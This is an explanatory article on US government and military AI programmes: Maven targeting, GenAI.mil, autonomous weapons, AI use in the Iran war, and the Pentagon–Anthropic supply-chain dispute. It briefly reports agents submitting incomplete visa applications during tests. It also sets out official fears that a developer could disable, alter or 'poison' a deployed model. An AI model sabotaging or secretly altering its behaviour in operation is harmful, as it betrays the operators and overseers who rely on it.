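# Government and military AI programmes as a national security question

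## What a government AI programme is

A government AI programme is a state's organised effort to buy, steer or build artificial intelligence for its own use, most often in its armed forces and intelligence services. The United States has run such programmes since the 1960s. Private companies, mainly American and Chinese, now build the most capable systems, so a government that wants them has to buy them, direct the firms that make them, or build its own. The choice became a national security question because some officials and researchers believe the first state to reach very capable AI could gain lasting dominance over the others.

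### The technology in brief

The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which cost very large sums to train. In training, developers run a program over vast amounts of text, computer code and images, and adjust its internal numbers, of which there are billions or more, to improve its predictions. They then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The internal numbers, called model weights, are stored as a large file. The weights are worth stealing because anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it.

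Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Someone who steals a model's weights still needs compute to run the model at any significant scale. Compute is also the most tangible part of AI because it consists of chips, buildings and electricity. A state can count chips or stop them at a border far more easily than it can stop ideas from spreading.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a possible future form of AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Authors set different thresholds for AGI, so two forecasts of it may not be about the same thing. Superintelligence would be AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all of that work.

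"Superintelligence" now also has an official meaning in the United States. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reproduces the order's definition, which is the one US law already used for AI. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, including programs that rank job applications. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* pointed out the likely confusion with the researchers' sense, which is the only one that matters in arguments about dominance. The official meaning may change, because the order also directs the president's science adviser to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

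One frontier model can serve a bank, an infantry brigade and a spy agency because training gives it general skills. A model that can translate a customer's complaint can also translate an intercepted phone call, and one that can find flaws in software can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them. To move a model from one use to another, engineers copy the weights onto a classified network, connect the model to different data and change the rules on what it will refuse. The US Department of War (the administration's name since September 2025 for the Department of Defense, or Pentagon) runs its staff platform, GenAI.mil, on versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which are also consumer products. Military use is hard to govern separately because a rule about chips, weights or releases also affects the civilian product.

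### Four degrees of state involvement

Much of the public debate uses the word "nationalisation". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the term "can obscure as much as it clarifies". A government can have a great deal of say over a model without owning it, and it can own shares in a company without having any say. It is usually clearer to ask who decides what is trained, and who may use it.

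| The state as | Who decides what is trained | Who decides who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The firm | The firm; the state uses the model on agreed terms |
| Supervisor | The firm, within limits the state sets | The firm, though the state can block a release or a user |
| Commanding partner | The state, for the models the arrangement covers | The state, for those models |
| Owner | The state | The state |

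A government acting as a customer influences an AI firm mainly through its budget, by offering more money or taking its business elsewhere. As a supervisor, it can use licences, safety tests, security rules and export controls to stop a model, but it cannot make the firm build one it does not want to build. As a commanding partner, it can do so because a contract or an emergency law lets officials set the goals of a training run, which the firm's own staff carry out.

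The test is least clear when separating a commanding partner from an owner, since the state decides in both cases. Under a commanding partner, the firm can regain the decision when the contract expires or the emergency ends, and in the meantime it may keep selling its other models as it likes. If the state owns the developer, there is no independent firm to regain the decision.

Two terms from the debate fit onto this scale. Soft nationalisation is state control over private developers through contracts, security rules, testing and emergency powers, without ownership, so it covers the supervisor and the commanding partner. A national project is a programme in which a state owns or directly commands the development of frontier AI, usually in one organisation. A private effort under state command is therefore both. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of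 Artificial Intelligence*, a polemic from a free-market think tank, uses "soft" nationalisation differently, applying it to equity stakes and wealth-sharing deals, which may involve no control.

### Cases that strain the scheme

Suppose a firm trains a model for classified use. If it adapts a model it has already built and sells the result to an agency, the state is a customer with unusual requirements. If the contract specifies the training data, the goals and the list of users, the state is the commanding partner for that model but still an ordinary customer for everything else the firm makes. The test therefore applies to a model or a programme, not to a whole company, because one company can have several kinds of relationship with the same government.

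Minority shareholdings are harder to classify, and they came under discussion in 2026. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity. India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a domestic developer that has had public support, according to reports discussed in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026). Kalash favours small stakes without votes, whose returns could go into a public fund. Such a stake changes nothing under the test, because the treasury gets a share of the profits but no power over the company's decisions.

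Kalash nonetheless concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun, because he counts subsidies, dependence on state purchases, export controls and the allocation of compute as part of it. That definition is too broad to be useful, because it implies that a government begins to nationalise anything it buys in quantity. His point that small stakes can grow is stronger. Dolan notes in the Reuters column *Automatic for the people?* that the US government took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, that the holding rose from $10 billion to about $50 billion, and that President Trump then said he "should have asked for more". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take half of each big AI company, through a fund that would give the public a role in deciding the technology's future. Holding half the shares, with voting rights, would bring the state close to ownership.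 Even a stake without voting rights might bias a regulator's judgement, because the government would lose money if it blocked a release.

A national laboratory that rents private models is a customer of the firm that makes them, even though the government owns the buildings, pays the scientists and may keep all of the work secret. The firm decided what the models were trained to do and can change its terms when the contract runs out. The laboratory would become an owner only by training models itself, and training a small specialised model for physics would not make it the owner of a frontier model.

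### From Strategic Computing to the private lead

For decades the state led AI development and companies followed. The Pentagon was the largest American funder of advanced computer science from the early 1960s, according to Salisbury's *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (2020). Its research agency, DARPA (the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency), was responsible for major advances in the field. DARPA's main attempt at machine intelligence, the Strategic Computing Initiative, ran from 1983 to 1993.

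The founding plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), used a radar failure to illustrate the military problem. In a recent conflict, enemy aircraft had approached in groups of four and then split in four directions. The radar's computer kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost them all, and programmers back home needed several days to correct it. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt on the spot. It proposed an autonomous vehicle, an electronic associate for pilots and a battle management system for aircraft carrier groups, and estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* cites specific targets such as real-time understanding of speech with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office, or 500 words amid noise.

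By the test above, DARPA was a commanding partner because it set the goals, while universities and firms did the work. Japan had just announced a "Fifth Generation" computer project aimed at AI, and fear of Japanese competition helped win support for the programme.

DARPA spent $1.0 billion and did not get machine intelligence, but some of its projects succeeded. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard history, describes the mixed results. Speech recognition and language programs met or beat their goals. The navy got two useful expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as rules. By some accounts, a logistics program called DART did enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all the programme's spending on AI. But DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's associate, and no one managed to build the general-purpose expert system intended for every application.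 The programme ended on 30 June 1993, with little notice, according to the book. Japan's project had not overtaken the United States, whose lead in AI grew over the decade.

Strategic Computing failed for reasons that bear on any later national project. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme in ten years, and Salisbury adds the budget cuts that began in 1985. Roland and Shiman see a deeper problem in the schedule, which depended on parts that nobody had invented, whereas the parts for something like the Apollo spacecraft exist or are within reach. This is a serious warning about dates and milestones, but weaker evidence that states in particular cannot build AI. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two private expert-system companies that DARPA supported, did not flourish either, and the planned machines were to run ten billion instructions a second, which an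 ordinary phone now exceeds. Perhaps no organisation could have succeeded with the chips and methods of the time.

By the time of the Pentagon's next landmark effort, Project Maven, much of the expertise had moved to private companies. The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 to bring AI into military work, beginning with software that picked out objects in drone video, and hired Google to help. Google employees protested, some resigned, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. Maven continued with other suppliers and is still in use, but the Pentagon had learned that a supplier could refuse work because its engineers objected.

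China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Congress responded to the growing rivalry by creating the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and it treated staying ahead of China as essential. It called for much more public funding for research and for the armed forces to be ready to use AI by 2025. It did not propose that the government build the leading systems itself.

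Money explains much of the reversal. DARPA's billion dollars covered a decade. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* cites a St. Louis Fed analysis that found AI-related spending accounted for around 38% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, though not every economist accepts the arithmetic. The direction of supply has also changed. In 1983 DARPA planned to pass its results to industry to build into products, but now companies build the products first and the armed forces ask for a version.

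Leverage moved to private firms along with the work of developing AI. The firms hold the model weights, employ the people who know how to train the next model, write the terms of use, and earn most of their income from non-military customers. In early 2026, the Department of War clashed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over the military use of AI. According to The Cairo Review, the clash brought to public attention a question once confined to specialists: when would a government decide that an AI developer is too important to leave in private hands?

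Assessing government AI programmes as a national security question first requires knowing which states run them and whether those states act as customers, supervisors, commanding partners or owners. It also requires knowing what a first mover would gain, since a few months' edge in a useful technology would justify very different measures from lasting dominance over every other state. If the gain is large, a further question is whether a state should own the effort. Altman, whose company such a project might absorb, said during the Anthropic dispute that he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but added, as Futurism reported, that this did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory".

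## United States military and intelligence programmes

The United States armed forces use AI for work ranging from picking bombing targets to filling in travel forms, and they buy most of it from private companies. The government is mainly a customer, because the companies mostly decide what is trained. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to four developers of frontier models (OpenAI in June, then Google, xAI and Anthropic in July). BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* gives the total as up to $800 million, though actual spending can be far lower.

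Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026. According to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026), the strategy aims to remove bureaucratic barriers, encourage experiments and bring frontier models into operations quickly. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, divides the work into office tasks, intelligence and warfighting, and says warfighting has priority.

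Most of the money the Pentagon requested for AI and autonomy in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, was for drone aircraft. The request had a separate line for AI and autonomy for the first time, worth $13.4 billion out of $1.01 trillion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, $9.4 billion of that (about 70%) was for drone aircraft, $1.7 billion for autonomous vessels and $1.2 billion (9%) for supporting software.

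### Maven, from sensor to strike

The Maven Smart System is the military's main AI platform for finding targets and managing battles. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, developed it for Project Maven after Google left the project. It is now available to all the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run US operations in a region or in a field such as space.

Maven gathers data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Image-recognition programs then search the pictures for objects such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stores. A yellow box on the operator's screen marks a possible target, while a blue outline marks friendly forces or a no-strike zone. Another program proposes a weapon and the aircraft or other platform to deliver it. Staff are then supposed to check the proposal, and a commander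 decides whether to attack. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

In late 2024, the Pentagon began adding Anthropic's language model, Claude, to an existing system. Staff have used the combined system to draft proposed targets, track supplies and summarise intelligence from the field. During planning for the attack on Iran, the system proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. After the strikes began, it helped assess the damage. These details come from unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Post. Ajker Patrika's *ইরানে মার্কিন হামলার কেন্দ্রীয় ভূমিকায় এআই, ব্যবহৃত হচ্ছে যেভাবে* carries the Post's report in Bengali.

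Maven has spread quickly. A five-year contract from May 2024 was meant to bring it to thousands of users at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), so most of the new users may not be choosing targets.

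The Maven contract's ceiling rose from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in May 2025. A Tom's Hardware headline gives $13 billion, which seems to be the figure for the whole AI and autonomy budget line. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. That status gives a system its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan, so it no longer depends on money for experiments.

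Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency oversaw Maven until the spring, said at a Palantir conference that the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly needed about 20 people to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. Tom's Hardware relays both figures, and neither includes an error rate. If 20 people split the review of 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per target. Nobody claims that the corps works this way, but as software speeds up the search, people must either spend less time checking each target or become the bottleneck.

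### Office work on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a web portal that gives the department's three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The department intends ChatGPT for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration. It suggests Grok for tasks including supply-chain work and market research for purchasing staff, according to Executive Gov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. Pentagon officials have boasted of using the portal to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

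The user figures are large but hard to interpret. Michael said in May that the department's AI users had grown from 80,000 to 1.5 million in a year. By the end of August, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once since its launch. About three weeks later, the Pentagon's top AI officer said that more than 2 million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Either the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok brought in several hundred thousand people at once, or the department changed how it counts users. The totals don't show how much work the portal saves in either case.

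Users of GenAI.mil are divided. Some told reporters that it is good for memos, slides and award citations, while others saw little military value in it. An anonymous official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that he pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. He complained that GenAI.mil would not let him build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) or connect it to his inbox. Yet the department had counted more than 100,000 custom agents on the portal by July, according to Edwards (2026), in an earlier article also headed *Cameron Stanley*. The official and the department may mean different things by "agent", since some products use the word for a chatbot with saved instructions.

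### Which models run on which networks

The Pentagon sorts its cloud systems by how sensitive their data is. GenAI.mil's three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest level for unclassified data. The department had relied on Claude alone for secret material, which needs separate networks. It decided to replace Claude after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use.

The replacement was quick. On 10 September 2026 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, that Maven had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven's operators now use ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said they preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both, but he is not a neutral judge, because his department is in a court dispute with Claude's developer. His argument against relying on one supplier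 does not depend on that dispute. If the supplier had fallen behind its rivals, the armed forces would have been stuck with a weaker model.

Sources conflict on which other firms' models run on classified networks. Edwards, citing Defense One, lists OpenAI, SpaceX, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon as providers to GenAI.mil at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are for classified data. The department's announcements, however, put the portal's models at Level 5. In the same article, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes GenAI.mil's move to higher levels as still planned. The list may instead describe companies cleared for classified work elsewhere in the department.

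The rules for such work are still unsettled. On 27 October Michael ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud companies can get security approval, network access and contracts for classified systems. An advisory board has 12 months to finish it, according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk.

The Pentagon is also short of compute. Mazol said at the September conference that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. It has asked Congress to fund a programme, AI Arsenal, under which the government would own data centres and contractors would run them. If a company trained a model there to the Pentagon's orders, the Pentagon could be the partner in charge rather than only a customer.

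### Autonomous weapons

Maven helps people choose targets, whereas an autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack a target without a further human decision. Many of the drones the Pentagon buys under the heading of autonomy cannot do this. They only navigate by themselves or fly under remote control.

Replicator was the Pentagon's best-known effort to buy cheap autonomous systems in large numbers. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023 as a way to counter China. The first contracts, in May 2024, covered aerial drones, uncrewed boats and defences against drones, and the department kept some of them secret. A second phase, from September 2024, concentrated on shooting down or disabling enemy drones. In 2025 a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over much of the original effort.

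On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the much larger Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer. He said that "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" had spread low-cost precision weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). By "superintelligence" he presumably meant AI in general, since an order the day before had introduced the word as the administration's official term for AI.

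The command does not yet exist in law. Weeks (2026) reported in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command' To Leverage 'Super Intelligence'* that the Pentagon wants to launch it by October 2027 and needs the approval of Congress. It would be the twelfth combatant command, and the first new one since Space Command in 2019. Hegseth promised it "service-like authorities", according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. Combatant commands normally fight with equipment that the army, navy and other services buy for them, so the phrase suggests that this one could buy its own. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command.

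Supporters of the change point to Ukraine, where drones may cause about 70% of Russian casualties. This is good evidence for using cheap drones in large numbers, but weaker evidence for autonomy, because people have flown many of those drones remotely.

### Intelligence and cyber operations

The intelligence agencies disclose much less. Since 2023, the CIA has had a chatbot called Osiris that helps analysts search and summarise unclassified and commercially available material. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, opened an AI Security Center the same year to defend American AI systems against theft and tampering. These disclosures reveal little about how the agencies use frontier models in secret operations. Ajker Patrika's account of the Washington Post report says Claude played a part in foiling terrorist plots and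 in the operation that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but does not explain what the model did in either case.

In October 2026 Feinberg ordered a trial of an Air Force system that uses AI to help decide how secret a document should be, a judgement that the department has reserved for specially designated officials. The department has a backlog of some 140 million pages on paper, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could correct the tendency to classify too much. He also warned that it could misclassify documents faster, and that an adversary might piece together a secret from items that were each harmless.

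The most specific public claim about AI in cyber operations comes from Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force. In November he said his team and cyber officers of the 101st Airborne Division had built an agent that cut one workflow from 100 hours to 15. Another of the team's agents shortened a reporting process for the White House's World Cup task force. MeriTalk, which reported the speech, gives no error rates or outside test results for either tool.

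Similar claims about the Iran war have come from Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, and Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command. Brennan, an Air Force officer, cites both in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

| Task | Time before | Time with AI | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|---|
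| One cyber workflow | 100 hours | 15 hours | Hetrick |
| World Cup incident reports | About 20 minutes | 90 seconds | Hetrick |
| Threat warnings to aircrew | 20 to 30 minutes | 2 to 3 seconds | Conley |
| Unspecified processes at Central Command | Hours or days | Seconds | Cooper |

These claims come from leaders of the units that built or used the tools, but the figures may still be accurate. Conley's is easy to believe because relaying a warning requires little judgement. It also has the clearest military value, since a crew that learns of a missile site 20 minutes sooner can avoid it. The cyber figure is harder to assess. Finishing in 15 hours is no gain if the agent misses an intruder, and only a comparison with human results on the same cases could rule that out.

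### The war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has been the largest test of these systems so far. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Cooper called nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Stanley said in September that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Central Command confirmed early on that it was using AI, but did not confirm which products. According to *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), the command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI tools did the first screening of incoming data and suggested points of interest, while people made the targeting decisions. Unnamed people familiar with the operations identified Maven and Claude to Manson, and officials have since talked openly about Maven's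 part. The use of AI in the campaign is well established, but its effect on the number of strikes is not. The size of an air campaign also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how long planners have had to prepare. Officials have given no estimate of what the same force would have hit without Maven.

The closest thing to an audit is the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry into a strike on the first day, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Most of what the public knows about the findings comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. Several Indian outlets summarised that investigation, so their agreement with one another is not independent confirmation.

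The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound by about 2017, and a football field a year later. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main database. The White House later ordered an overwhelming first assault, which left little time to finalise targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff do in minutes what had taken hours in earlier wars, and that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost staff to cuts, reviewed the site.

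Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a tool to look for such inconsistencies. The available reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school by itself, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly stresses. The false entry was years old, and officers working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake, but they would have had hours to notice it and less reason to assume that software had already checked the entry.

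In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies the existing process can repeat the error faster. He thinks it matters less whether a person or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Without those checks, an armed force cannot tell whether its tools have made things better or worse.

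The wider results are disputed. Cooper says the campaign achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to project power. In late November, however, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and few tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory. Maven was built to find targets and evidently found a great many, so the failure to win the war does not show that it worked badly. At Whitworth's rate, it could have proposed all 13,000 targets in 13 hours. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted.

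## How a state controls AI it does not own

Soft nationalisation, or state control of private AI developers without ownership, does not require a sweeping law. US officials have used contract terms, purchasing bans, emergency powers, export controls and safety tests, several of which Congress created with other industries in mind. Most of these tools work better for stopping a company than for making it do what it has refused to do, as the Pentagon tried with Anthropic in 2026.

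### Contracts, bans and emergency powers

Contract terms can settle which networks a model runs on, who may use it and for what. They bind a company only if it signs, but a large buyer can refuse to deal on any other terms. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a later ruling against him. Under that instruction, a company must either give up any limits stricter than the law or lose the sale, in which case Hegseth's department does without the model.

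A purchasing ban also affects the government's other suppliers. Two procurement laws, from 2010 and 2018, allow the secretary of war to exclude a company as a "supply chain risk". Contractors must then keep its products out of the government work the order covers. This can cost the company far more than one lost contract, but it cannot give the government a model on terms the company has rejected.

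The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to letting the president command companies. It lets the president require them to accept orders needed for national defence and fill those orders before other customers'. Presidents have mostly used it for physical goods. In a 2023 executive order, the Biden administration used it to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, but Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic but did not, so no court had to decide whether the government could use it to force a company to supply a model without its usual restrictions. Forcing a company to train a new model would be even harder, because the researchers who know how to do it can resign.

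Export controls can keep an AI product from a foreign buyer, but they give officials no say over which models a company trains or how Americans use them. Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The Biden administration also wrote a rule to control exports of some model weights, which the Trump administration dropped in May 2025.

### Tests, pledges and the Super Intelligence Force

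Testing a model before release lets officials look for dangers while the developer can still fix them. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 deals with this testing, and a voluntary review began in August. Companies can legally decline to take part, but those that want government contracts may hesitate to refuse.

The White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary too. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but that gives courts no basis to enforce them.

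On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy and recommend how the government should oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its three vice chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027.

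At its first meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's science council to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) also quotes Clayton as saying the Force had set out a "protocol and path" for carrying out the Accord. He has not published the details.

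Clayton has since talked more like a regulator. On 17 October he said the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", as reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was responding in part to the news that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. The Force is considering whether to make companies report such incidents, and its charter also mentions a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. A reporting duty would be a real power, since officials cannot respond to an incident they have not heard about, but companies would still decide what to build.

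Espionage could give the government a reason to go further. On 13 October prosecutors announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of hiding a recording device in an office used for confidential meetings, some about government work. Clayton warned afterwards that companies and the government "need to be wary", but he offered no rule (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). In early November the Justice Department set up a separate task force to protect American AI from foreign interference and misuse.

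Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objects that the Force has no strategy backed by legislation. That could change, because the Democrats won both houses in the November elections, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. The Force's report will reach Trump a few weeks after the new Congress convenes.

### How the Anthropic dispute began

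Anthropic was already a military supplier when the dispute started, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version of Claude, called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work with those two limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

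In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

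Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

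Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for payroll. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported it.

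Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and claimed that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If they did propose that, his objection is serious, because an officer under attack cannot wait for a company to answer. Yet on 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

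### Two statutes, two results

Hegseth used both procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge their use in different courts. Each law defines a supply chain risk by who might interfere with a system and how.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" the system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product |
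| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 covers hidden acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly argued over a contract. She also found the feared sabotage implausible. Anthropic had given unrebutted evidence that it could not view the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The department and its contractors tested every new model before using it. Government lawyers then pointed to the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try the same, and that its questions and public criticism set Anthropic apart.

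The D.C. Circuit read section 4713 much more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it to decline certain tasks. The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no hostile motive, according to a law-firm analysis in the National Law Review, but held that section 4713 did not require one.

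Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and should cover only acts of the same kind, meaning deliberate subversion or deception. Otherwise, she warned, the government could label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing a lawful restriction in good faith.

The majority can fairly point to the words "any person", which are wider than "an adversary". But a law can cover everyone and still apply only to harmful conduct, as the law against theft does. Henderson's reading also gives the references to sabotage and malice a purpose. If "manipulate" just means "control", Congress had little reason to mention them, because both are ways of controlling a product.

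The broad reading also covers ordinary businesses. The National Law Review analysis gives the example of an online software provider that can cut off customers who do not pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's analysis, raises the case of a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. The government may never go after such companies. The statute requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority weakened this safeguard by accepting that he wanted a "clean break" instead of a review of each system.

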